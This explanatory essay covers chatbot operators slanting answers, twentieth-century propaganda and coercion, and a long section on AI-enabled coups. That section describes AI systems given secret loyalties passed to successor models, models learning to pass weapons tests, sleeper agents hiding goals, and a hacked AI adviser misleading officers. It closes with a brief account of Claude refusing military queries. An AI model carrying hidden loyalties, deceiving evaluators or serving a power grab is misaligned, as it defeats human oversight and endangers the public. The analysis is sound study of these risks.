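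These incidents show that one change can alter a chatbot's answers to everyone overnight, but not that it changed anyone's mind. They came to light because the answers were so strange. A slight, steady slant would have drawn much less attention.

### Why giving everyone the same chatbot doesn't help

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on who has access to the most powerful AI. Giving everyone the same access would make those contests fairer between rival campaigns or between two neighbours. It would not reduce the advantage of the company that supplies the AI, because the company would still decide what the assistant favours.

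An operator's advantage can grow when many people share one assistant. Suppose 10,000 voters each ask an assistant about a local ballot measure, and the answers change one vote in 50, or 200 in all. If the voters used many unconnected assistants, each equally likely to lean either way, most of the changes would cancel out, and one side would typically gain about 14 more converts than the other. If they all used the same slanted assistant, all 200 changes would favour the same side.

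Two voters with the same subscription could also receive different political information, and neither would see the other's. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, ask several assistants the same questions. Grok adapted its answers most widely. After a conversation about abortion, it adjusted its answers on gun control to suit the user's politics, although the user had said nothing about guns.

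Users cannot rely on the assistant to check itself. If a user asks whether its advice about banks is biased, the same model that gave the advice writes the reply, under the same instructions.

### What limits an operator

Dana can ask a second chatbot. This works well if the two companies have different interests, since the same bank is unlikely to have paid both for the same answer. It works less well if all the chatbot companies earn money from advertising. In the book experiment, the five models, each from a different company, were about equally persuasive once instructed to persuade.

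Competition may also let people choose the slant they prefer. He and colleagues cite preliminary research suggesting that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok for fact-checks over the more neutral Perplexity. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) suggests that showing people chatbots with different characters might help them form their own views. But a company that supplied all the characters could still give every character the same slant.

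Leaks are a stronger check on written orders than on less explicit methods. A secret instruction to favour a politician has to be written in files that several employees can read, and any of them could leak it. To avoid this, a company can reward the behaviour in training while describing the aim vaguely, or leave an accidental slant uncorrected.

Some users notice that they are being steered, and hiding the attempt can make it less effective. Telling the book chatbots to hide their purpose roughly halved people's accuracy in identifying promoted books, but it also cut the share who chose one by 20 points. Operators also lose trust when they are caught. Participants in the advertising study called the practice manipulative once they knew about it. But in the book study, only 22% of people who met the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, so an operator could steer users considerably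 before many complained.

Outsiders also shape an AI system's answers. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train models. A company or government could publish large amounts of material to influence what models say. According to xAI, posts by ordinary X users made Grok's answers more extremist in July 2025.

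So an operator doesn't fully control what its chatbot favours. But outsiders can only add to the material, while the operator decides how much weight to give it and can change that decision without telling outsiders. Outside influence also gives the operator an excuse, because a paid recommendation can look just like one the model picked up from the web.

### What disclosure, separation and audits can reveal

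Publishing a system prompt exposes direct orders, such as one to ignore an owner's critics, and lets people see when the wording changes. It reveals nothing about the training data or the behaviour rewarded in training. Readers also can't always predict what a line will do. For example, xAI had to experiment to find out that a harmless-sounding instruction to match the tone of a post was harmful. Disclosure would be more useful if an independent inspector could confirm that the published text was everything the live model received.

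Separating advertising from advice would do more to protect users than labelling the advertising. One system would write the answer without knowing who had paid, and another would place advertisements outside that answer. The book experiment gives this some support. Sponsored books gained little when the chatbot described every book neutrally and only showed the sponsored ones first, whereas labels on a persuasive chatbot barely helped. An inspector could check whether payment data ever reached the system that wrote the advice.

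Separating advertising from the advice system wouldn't stop an operator from favouring its own products or politics, because no advertiser is involved. The operator could also train the advice system by rewarding replies that happened to increase sales, so an inspector would have to check the training as well.

Outside auditors can test an assistant's behaviour without the company's help. Suppose an assistant used to recommend a bank in 20% of suitable conversations and now does so in 25%. An individual user would never notice, but an auditor with about 1,100 scripted conversations from before the change and another 1,100 from after it would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would still not know whether the cause was a payment, a new model or better interest rates. If the slant had been there from the start, the auditor would have no neutral version to compare it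 with.

Scripted tests can also miss a slant that affects only certain people, and a company that recognises the auditor's accounts could give them less slanted answers. These tests don't measure how the answers affect users. Automated detectors track belief change poorly, so an auditor who wants to know whether a slant changes what users believe has to run an experiment with real people.

An auditor with access to the company's live prompts, advertising contracts, training objectives and conversation logs could find out who ordered a change and which users it reached. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of prompts and behaviour for this reason. An audit could still miss a secret loyalty (a hidden disposition in the model to serve one person or group) if it appeared in none of the records and no test triggered it.

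## What past regimes could make people do, and why they needed helpers

An operator with a slanted assistant could try to influence millions of people for years, longer than any experiment lasts. Twentieth-century governments had years to use radio, schools, secret police and prison camps, and their record is the best available evidence of how far a ruler can direct a population.

People can comply without believing, so that record is easy to misread. In *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), the Czech dissident Václav Havel described a greengrocer who displays the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop. He has no particular views about the world's workers, but he puts up the sign because leaving it out could get him into trouble. A government that measured its support by counting such signs would overestimate it, and might discover the mistake only when shopkeepers stopped being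 afraid.

### German radio changes sides

People choose what they listen to, so a study that compared listeners with non-listeners would mostly show that Nazi supporters were more likely to listen to Nazi radio. Economists have avoided this problem by using differences in terrain. Hills block radio signals, so two similar towns can have very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

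In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues estimated signal strength across Germany from the location and power of transmitters and the surrounding terrain. They used radio subscriptions to check that more people listened where the signal was stronger, then compared election results in areas with stronger and weaker signals. Until 1932, political news on the radio was slanted against the Nazis, and the party did worse where reception was better. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over broadcasting. In the election of 5 March, better reception increased the Nazi vote.

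The reversal makes the study convincing. If places with good reception had simply been more liberal, they would still have been more liberal five weeks later.

Once the Nazis had full power, radio propaganda brought in new party members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. It was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, but reduced support for the Nazi message where antisemitism had been weak.

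A broadcaster has to send the same programme to both kinds of place. A chatbot could in principle argue differently with each listener and avoid provoking the hostile ones, so the German result may understate what an operator could do. However, in the experiments on personalisation, tailoring added less than a point to the effect of a single conversation.

### The hate station in Rwanda

In April 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority seized the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. By July they had killed at least half a million people. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station founded by Hutu hardliners, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged its listeners to kill them.

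*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence in Rwanda the radio station RTLM caused, using the fact that hills blocked its signal in some places. It compares radio coverage in each village with the number of people later prosecuted for violence there (about 509,000 across all villages). A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage was associated with 12–13% more perpetrators. From this, the paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10% of the total, to RTLM. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no such effect, so the effect probably came from what RTLM broadcast.

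Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts drew 6,000 extra people into militia violence in the villages that could hear them, and 16,000 through their influence on neighbouring villages. This fits interviews in which perpetrators described a few local leaders who listened to the radio and then recruited others in person.

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the Rwandan genocide. His paper *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* compared four possible maps of the station's range with the dates on which killing began in different districts. None clearly matched. The violence started early in some of the most mountainous areas, where reception should have been poor. The international court that convicted RTLM's founders listed about ten occasions when the station named a person or place that killers then attacked. Straus points out that even 200 such cases would be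 a small share of the attacks. He concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" impact, a judgement he repeated in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

Another critic questions whether reception is a good measure of listening. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, notes that 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio, although Yanagizawa-Drott's data put only about 20% of the population within range. People elsewhere in Africa carried radios to the fields, and many Rwandan fields were on slopes with better reception than the houses below. One militiaman spent his mornings listening to a radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also tested Yanagizawa-Drott's model on villages left out of the calculation and found that including radio reception did not improve its predictions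 of violence.

These objections weaken the exact figure of 51,000 more than the general finding. If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the comparison would normally understate RTLM's influence, although Danning gives reasons why the errors might not have this effect. The prediction test is also hard for a small effect to pass, because a factor that caused a tenth of the violence could still be of little help in forecasting which village would be worst.

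Danning accepts that 10% is a modest estimate, and that most researchers who interviewed perpetrators think radio had some effect. Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them face to face. On both sides' accounts, then, radio mobilised a minority of perpetrators, and recruiters were needed to mobilise the rest.

RTLM may have influenced some people without changing their beliefs. The station made it clear that the government would not punish people who killed Tutsis or took their property, which matters to someone who already wants his neighbour's land. A chatbot could credibly promise that only if a state backed it. Even then, it would speak to people one at a time, whereas RTLM's listeners knew that their neighbours were hearing the same thing.

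### New textbooks in China

The Rwandan and German studies measured what people did, not how far their opinions had changed, but a study of Chinese schools measured opinions directly. Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government introduced a new politics curriculum for senior high schools, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' views. Provinces adopted it in different years, and it applied only to pupils entering senior high school. Two pupils from the same province, a year apart in age, could therefore have spent three years on entirely different textbooks.

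For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University who had used one version or the other. They compared the change between year groups in provinces that had switched with the change in provinces that had not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between provinces and of anything that affected all students of a given age.

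Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought bribery was less common, and saw China as more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestrained democracy. These views shifted by about 10–20% of a standard deviation. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the books did not simply make students more trusting overall.

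Cantoni and colleagues also calculated the persuasion rate, which is the share of students who came to hold a view because of the new books, among those who would otherwise have rejected it. The median rate across the questions was 8%, or about one in twelve. Earlier studies had found rates of 3–8% for Fox News in the United States.

The government did not get everything it wanted. The curriculum was meant to increase students' concern for the environment, but that concern fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. Political activity such as voting did not change significantly either, perhaps because students in Beijing had few chances to be politically active. Students made fewer risky investments, which fits their new doubts about markets.

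The students were among the best in China and had learned the textbooks for a highly competitive exam. They knew who had written the textbooks and could read other views online, yet the effect lasted for years. This counts against the hope that people will discount a message once they know its source. The comparison with AI is weak in another way, because nobody has to memorise what a chatbot tells them.

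### What the Stasi's labour bought

East Germany had schools and broadcasting of this kind for forty years, but it still employed many people to watch the population. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of about 16.4 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Historians usually put the number of unofficial informers at about 189,000, or one for every 87 inhabitants. Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk has argued that the true number was nearer 109,000, because the usual count includes people who informed on nobody.

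Most of this labour went into gathering information. Officers steamed open letters, tapped telephones and wrote reports, leaving behind about 111 kilometres of files. Informers reported what people said in person, such as a pastor's remarks at a friend's kitchen table.

The Stasi used this knowledge to break up opposition early and quietly. A 1976 directive set out methods it called *Zersetzung*, or decomposition. Officers spread rumours that a dissident was an informer or an adulterer, arranged for him to fail at work, and set members of his group against one another. Each operation depended on knowing the victim well. Victims often couldn't tell whether anyone was causing their troubles.

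The spying also had lasting effects on people who were never its targets. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of East Germany's internal district borders, where the number of informers changed abruptly because each district had its own Stasi office running them. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less.

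The labour did not make people believe in the regime. In East Germany's local elections of May 1989, officials reported that 98.85% of voters had backed the single approved list. They had falsified the count, but church and opposition groups who watched it still found that most voters had backed the list. Ten months later, in the country's first free election, the renamed ruling party got 16.4%. Much of the earlier vote, like the greengrocer's sign, had shown only that people would comply.

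Software can read letters far faster than Stasi officers could, and people now type into chatbots much that they once said only at home. An AI operator would therefore start ahead of the Stasi in collecting information. But collecting information was only part of the Stasi's work, and in October 1989 the Stasi did not lack information. Its reports that autumn described the public mood fairly accurately.

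### Milgram's shock machine

Force and surveillance seem to produce mostly compliance, which can take little pressure to get. In 1961 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, set out to measure how little. He paid 40 men from the New Haven area $4.50 each to take part in what he told them was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher" and an accomplice, a mild-mannered accountant, the "learner".

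The volunteer watched as the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. For each wrong answer, the volunteer had to give the learner an electric shock, working his way up 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter gave one of four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

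In Milgram's experiment, 26 of the 40 men went on to 450 volts. Yale students had predicted that about one in a hundred would. *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports how the result changed when Milgram altered the set-up.

| Set-up | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Original experiment | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter gave his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
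| Two other "teachers" refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer did a minor task | 37 of 40 |

Later researchers have questioned what Milgram measured. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter often went well beyond his four replies. Some volunteers had suspected a trick. In a 2020 reanalysis of Milgram's follow-up questionnaire, Perry and colleagues found that volunteers who fully believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop. This suggests that some of the 26 went on because they didn't think they were hurting anybody.

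Others accept the result but doubt that it was obedience. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 28 of his 40 volunteers were ready to continue past that point. He and two colleagues found that nobody went on after being told "You have no other choice", the only one of the experimenter's four replies that is plainly an order. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher therefore argue that Milgram's volunteers were willing helpers who cooperated because they thought the research was worthwhile.

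That makes the experiment more like propaganda than it first appears. People did something terrible on a stranger's instructions in under an hour, without threats, but they seem to have needed a cause they could respect, backed by an institution they trusted.

An AI system giving instructions over the internet is closer to the telephone version of Milgram's experiment, in which some volunteers gave weaker shocks than they reported. In a small Canadian experiment from 2013, 12 of 14 people kept renaming computer files to the end of a long, tedious session when a human experimenter urged them on, compared with 6 of 13 when a small robot did. The last row of the table is more worrying, because almost everyone carried on when their own part was minor and another person did the harm. A worker who gets one piece of a divided job is in a similar position, though she may not know there is any harm.

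### The brainwashing scare

During the Korean War, Americans came to fear that their enemies could change what people believed as well as make them obey. Edward Hunter, a journalist who had worked for American intelligence, introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in 1950. Dozens of captured American airmen then confessed to dropping germ bombs. When the war ended, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with their captors. Many people concluded that Chinese interrogators had a scientific method for replacing people's beliefs.

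Investigators who looked for this method did not find it. Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, two Cornell doctors who had studied the question for the American government, reported in 1956 that Chinese and Soviet interrogators relied on old police techniques. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the Air Force, questioned returning airmen and reported that their captors had kept them alone, exhausted and underfed, threatened them, granted small favours, and enforced trivial rules until giving in became a habit. He thought these methods were effective at producing compliance, including false confessions.

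Chinese attempts to convert American prisoners during the Korean War rarely succeeded. About 4,400 prisoners came home, while roughly one in 200 stayed, and most of those who stayed later left China. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners, found a good deal of collaboration but little lasting change of belief. The returning men had a strong motive to deny any change, because the army was prosecuting some of them for collaborating. But if many had converted, more of them should have shown it in later years.

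The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton found somewhat deeper effects in people who had been through "thought reform" in Chinese prisons and colleges. Some came out confused or with real sympathy for their captors, and a few stayed convinced of what they had been taught. The prisons achieved even this only by controlling every hour of a prisoner's day and having cellmates criticise her in shifts.

The scare itself did further harm. In 1953 the Central Intelligence Agency began MKUltra, a secret programme that looked for ways to control the mind but never found a reliable one. As part of the programme, people were given LSD without being told.

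An AI system doesn't control a person's food and sleep, so it lacks the means that worked on prisoners in Korea. But those prisoners knew that their interrogator was an enemy and could hold something back, while someone who confides in a chatbot every evening has no such warning.

### Why rulers need other people

A regime needs people to open the letters, guard the prisoners and carry the message from the radio from house to house. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in about 1550, the French law student Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and that his subjects have lent him whatever else he uses to oppress them. They don't need to attack him, La Boétie wrote, because he will fall if they stop supporting him.

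La Boétie also explained why they seldom do. Five or six people have direct access to the tyrant and share in his profits. Six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand under the six hundred, until a great many people have something to lose. This arrangement doesn't require anyone to love the tyrant or even know him, only that each person has a reason to please the one above. An AI system that paid its helpers could use the same arrangement while remaining unknown to nearly all of them.

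David Hume argued in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741) that because the governed are always stronger than their governors, the governors "have nothing to support them but opinion." He distinguished opinion of interest, the sense that the government is useful, from opinion of right, the belief that these particular people are entitled to rule. But Hume saw that a ruler doesn't need everyone's good opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals against their wishes, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion."

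Hume's remark fits both kinds of evidence above. A ruler can govern most people through compliance alone, as long as a smaller group is willing to enforce it.

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the idea into a handbook for resistance. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) divides a ruler's power into authority, people, skills, material resources, the ability to punish, and habits or beliefs that favour obedience. Other people supply all of these and can withhold them. The book lists 198 ways to withhold them, including strikes, boycotts and deliberate slowness.

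Sharp's account works badly when a ruler needs nothing from his victims. Rwanda's Tutsis could not have stopped the killing by refusing to cooperate, because the killers depended on Hutu recruits, not on the Tutsis' work or consent. Oil money or a foreign army can also make a ruler independent of most of his own people.

Whose cooperation matters, then, and what does it cost? Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow offer a way to work it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their selectorate theory uses these quantities:

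- *S*, the selectorate, is the number of people with some say in who rules.
- *W*, the winning coalition, is the number of those people whose support the ruler must keep.
- *W/S* is, in the simplest version of the theory, a supporter's chance of a place in the next ruler's coalition if this one falls.

Suppose a ruler has 100 million a year to hand out and needs 1,000 supporters, whom he can choose from a selectorate (the pool of eligible people) of a million. Each supporter gets 100,000 a year. A rival can promise them the same amount for helping him take power, but once in power he can choose a different thousand from the same million. A general who changes sides then has a one in a thousand chance of keeping his income, so his expected income falls from 100,000 a year to 100. This gives him a strong reason to stay loyal even if the country is run badly.

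Suppose instead that the ruler needs 500,000 supporters out of the million. Each gets only 200 a year, and one who changes sides still has an even chance of a place among the new ruler's supporters. Private rewards no longer buy much loyalty, so the ruler does better to spend the money on roads and courts that everyone can use. The theory therefore predicts that countries are better governed when their rulers need more supporters.

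The evidence for that prediction is disputed, partly because nobody can observe *W* directly. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that several of the theory's main results disappear once the analysis properly accounts for how democratic a country is. The theory also treats *W* as set by a country's institutions and explains little about why a ruler needs those particular people. Part of the reason is that rulers have always needed them to carry out the work of ruling.

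### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government. The government had brought in some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and hospitals had prepared extra blood. The country's leaders had publicly defended the shooting of protesters in Beijing that June, so the marchers had good reason to expect to be shot at too.

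Then the chain of command began to fail. Some militiamen did not report for duty. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two other citizens in an appeal for calm, which went out over the city's loudspeakers. The acting party chief in Leipzig rang Egon Krenz, who was responsible for security in Berlin, and Krenz said he would ring back. The local commanders saw that the crowd was far too big to disperse without great bloodshed and pulled their men back. By the time Krenz rang back, the march was nearly over. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

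The economist Timur Kuran explained in *Now Out of Never* (1991) why such collapses surprise everyone. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. One will protest alone, the next will join if one other person is already protesting, the next if two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second person instead waits until two others are protesting, the first protests alone. Everyone's opinion of the government is the same in both cases. The Stasi's surveillance had kept people from discovering how many others were waiting, and each large march gave them a better idea.

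Soldiers and officials watch one another in the same way. On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB and the defence minister, announced that they had taken power from Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB's special unit, refused to do it, and several army commanders stalled. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles. On 21 August, the defence minister ordered the troops to leave Moscow.

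Alpha had been willing to use force in January, when it stormed the television tower in Vilnius and more than a dozen civilians died. The leadership in Moscow then denied responsibility. In August the plotters again avoided signing clear orders, and the officers could see that they themselves would be blamed.

In Beijing the chain of command held. Crowds blocked the first troops who tried to enter the city in May 1989. Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men against the protesters. The army arrested and replaced him, and a court martial later sent him to prison. The leadership brought in troops from several parts of the country and gave them an unmistakable order to clear the streets. On the night of 3 June the troops fired on the crowds. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand.

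One general's refusal was not enough, because his superiors were united and could replace him. In Leipzig and Moscow, the people at the top hesitated to put their names to an order, and those below them noticed. Helpers can therefore stop a ruler who needs them, but only if enough of them refuse at about the same time.

That chance also depends on what the helpers can see. Alpha's officers went to look at the crowd around the parliament before they decided. A courier whom an agent pays twenty pounds to deliver a sealed box sees no such crowd and has no colleagues whose doubts she might notice.

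## How AI could let a small group rule without helpers

Helpers can stop a ruler by refusing an order, as the Alpha officers did in Moscow, or by revealing his plans. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could do the helpers' work and so remove both checks. One person might then seize control of a country, even an established democracy.

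The report concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, and would control robots able to replace soldiers and labourers. According to the report, many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. Someone who expects machines to need people for physical work for another fifty years, as Timothy Lee does, can discount the parts of the argument that depend on robots, but not the parts about officials and office work.

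### Loyal staff, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Someone could build AI systems with a secret loyalty. Or a few people could have access to abilities that nobody else can match.

AI systems could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the American Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's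 control of the military, but he couldn't be confident that its text would forbid an army of robots loyal to one person.

AI systems could pass a secret loyalty on to the systems they build. Suppose the head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey him. He orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation builds the same loyalty into its successors. Years later, one of those successors designs weapons for the army. The army tests the weapons carefully before buying them, but by then the AI systems have had years to learn how to pass such tests.

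Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to plant a hidden goal in a well-known model without colleagues noticing. The danger it describes comes later, when AI systems do most of the work of building AI and few people are left to notice.

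Exclusive access to an AI model can begin as a sensible precaution. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too good at hacking to release to the public. It gave access to its own staff, some customers and companies such as Apple and Google, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their software. This probably made attacks by criminals less likely, but it also let one company choose who could prepare for them.

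Each development would help different plotters in different ways.

| | Military coup | Elected leader removing checks | Private group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Robots obey one commander, even against the law | Software replaces officials who might refuse or leak | Software replaces engineers who might object |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons pass their tests, then obey someone outside the chain of command | Seldom needed, because the leader can demand loyalty openly | The main route into the army and government |
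| Exclusive access | Plotters hack the army's machines or mislead its officers | Superior legal and political strategy | The company designs and builds weapons in secret |

### Fifty helpers or five

AI could make a plot less likely to be exposed by reducing the number of people involved. Suppose a plot needs fifty people who know about it, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that all fifty keep quiet is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or about 36%. If AI replaces all but five of them, the chance rises to about 90%.

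Real helpers don't decide independently whether to talk, because they hear the same news and watch one another for signs of doubt. Suppose that in nine plots out of ten, everyone expects the leader to win and nobody talks. In the tenth, something goes wrong and each helper has a 20% chance of talking. The average risk from each person is still 2%, but cutting the number of helpers from fifty to five now raises the chance that the plot stays secret only from 90% to 93%.

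Most conspiracies probably fall between these examples. The plotter gains most from AI if his helpers would have decided independently of one another. If they would have lost their nerve together, as the militiamen and officials did in Leipzig, he has to replace nearly all of them to be safe.

Copies of one AI model are even less independent than people. The same model can respond differently to the same request, but its copies share their training, so if one would almost certainly obey an order, nearly all would. A million robots running one model might therefore be little more likely to produce a refusal than a handful. A plotter could also test his orders on a private copy thousands of times before giving them to the robots. A general planning a coup could not test his orders on his officers this way, because one of them would report him.

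### Why a tenth of an army may be enough

Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, gives another reason why soldiers' decisions depend on one another. Soldiers facing a coup want above all to avoid fighting their own side, so they join whoever they expect to win. A plotter's main task is to make everyone expect him to win. He might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support him, or call the generals together, declare that they have all agreed, and count on nobody objecting.

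A minority can seize power because the majority don't know they are the majority. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a tenth of a country's military AI might be enough, if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In that case, telling military AI to stay out of politics as a safeguard would help the plotter by keeping the other systems from intervening.

Officers who all rely on one AI adviser would also be easy to mislead. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack the adviser and have it tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Plotters have used captured radio stations for the same purpose, but an officer who hears a broadcast knows that they may control the station. He would probably trust advice from a system he has consulted every day for years.

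Established democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Forethought fears that robots would replace these soldiers. A plotter still has to persuade soldiers until an army has robots that can fight without human operators and are deployed widely enough to decide the outcome.

### What an elected leader could do in the open

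An elected leader who wants to stay in power usually removes the checks on him one at a time by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a healthy democracy to authoritarian rule over several decades. Such a leader needs less secrecy than a general or a company because he can give a legal reason for each step.

A leader needs officials, who can delay, leak or refuse. Forethought worries most about AI replacing the staff of bodies that exist to restrain him, such as electoral commissions. Governments also leave many existing laws largely unenforced because they lack the staff. With AI doing that work, a leader could enforce those laws against his opponents alone. If most of his government's revenue came from taxing AI companies, he would also have less reason to keep ordinary taxpayers prosperous, just as some oil-rich governments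 neglect their citizens.

These are predictions about future systems. The East German government might have survived if software had both collected information and done the work of police and militiamen. Software that only collected information would not have saved it, because it already had plenty.

AI might also help a government that took power in a coup to keep it. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about military rulers in Ghana who handed back power because people throughout society were so dissatisfied. The country couldn't function without the public's cooperation. Strikes would be far less effective if machines could replace the workers.

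Davidson thinks this danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where the leader has already removed most checks on their power. Foreign companies could refuse to sell their AI to such governments, or sell versions that won't help centralise power. But a surveillance system can be split into many narrow tasks that each look harmless, and Davidson expects China to eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell it to autocracies. He admitted that preventing this sometimes seems hopeless to him.

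### Why a company would find it harder

Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to stage a coup. He said this was because the weapons need soldiers, whom the manufacturer doesn't command, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. Robots could replace the soldiers, and manufacturers would not need to conspire if one company's AI designed everybody's weapons.

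A company would automatically have exclusive access to its newest models. But its head couldn't openly demand that the army's robots obey him, so he would have to make them secretly loyal to him and risk being found out. Davidson told AXRP that someone might invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose the scheme. Surviving records of the training data might also expose it.

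The loyalty would also have to spread to other systems. An army will rely on hundreds of specialised systems from different contractors, rather than a chatbot, for tasks such as controlling drones. The company's AI would have to design all of these systems to stay under its control without the contractors or the army's security staff noticing. Davidson thinks this may prove impossible.

A company could do without the army by building its own weapons. Forethought imagines a firm that has replaced all its workers with robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to build swarms of tiny drones. This needs no secret loyalty or hacking, but it needs machines that can invent and manufacture new weapons faster than a government can react. Davidson himself associates this route with the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about AI.

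So the elected leader has the easier path, because he can ask for obedience in public and already commands an army.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 an AI company and the American government went to court over who decides what military AI may refuse to do. Neither side was planning a coup, but the dispute concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses of AI that would replace people who might refuse to take part.

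Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline of the dispute from a court opinion. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th.

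President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can also stop military contractors from using them. The department argued that a private supplier shouldn't dictate how the military uses what it buys. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

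Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Anthropic won | The government won, 2–1 |
| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for its public criticism | The law covers the risk that a supplier might limit a system, even without bad intent |
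| Effect | Permanently blocks one designation | Leaves the other in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models that the military had installed. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also found it contradictory that Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, as though the country couldn't do without it, days before calling the company a threat. She accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose another supplier.

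The Department of War feared that people could die if an AI model refused an order during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence behind this fear. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms. The D.C. Circuit's majority found the department's fear reasonable, but the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

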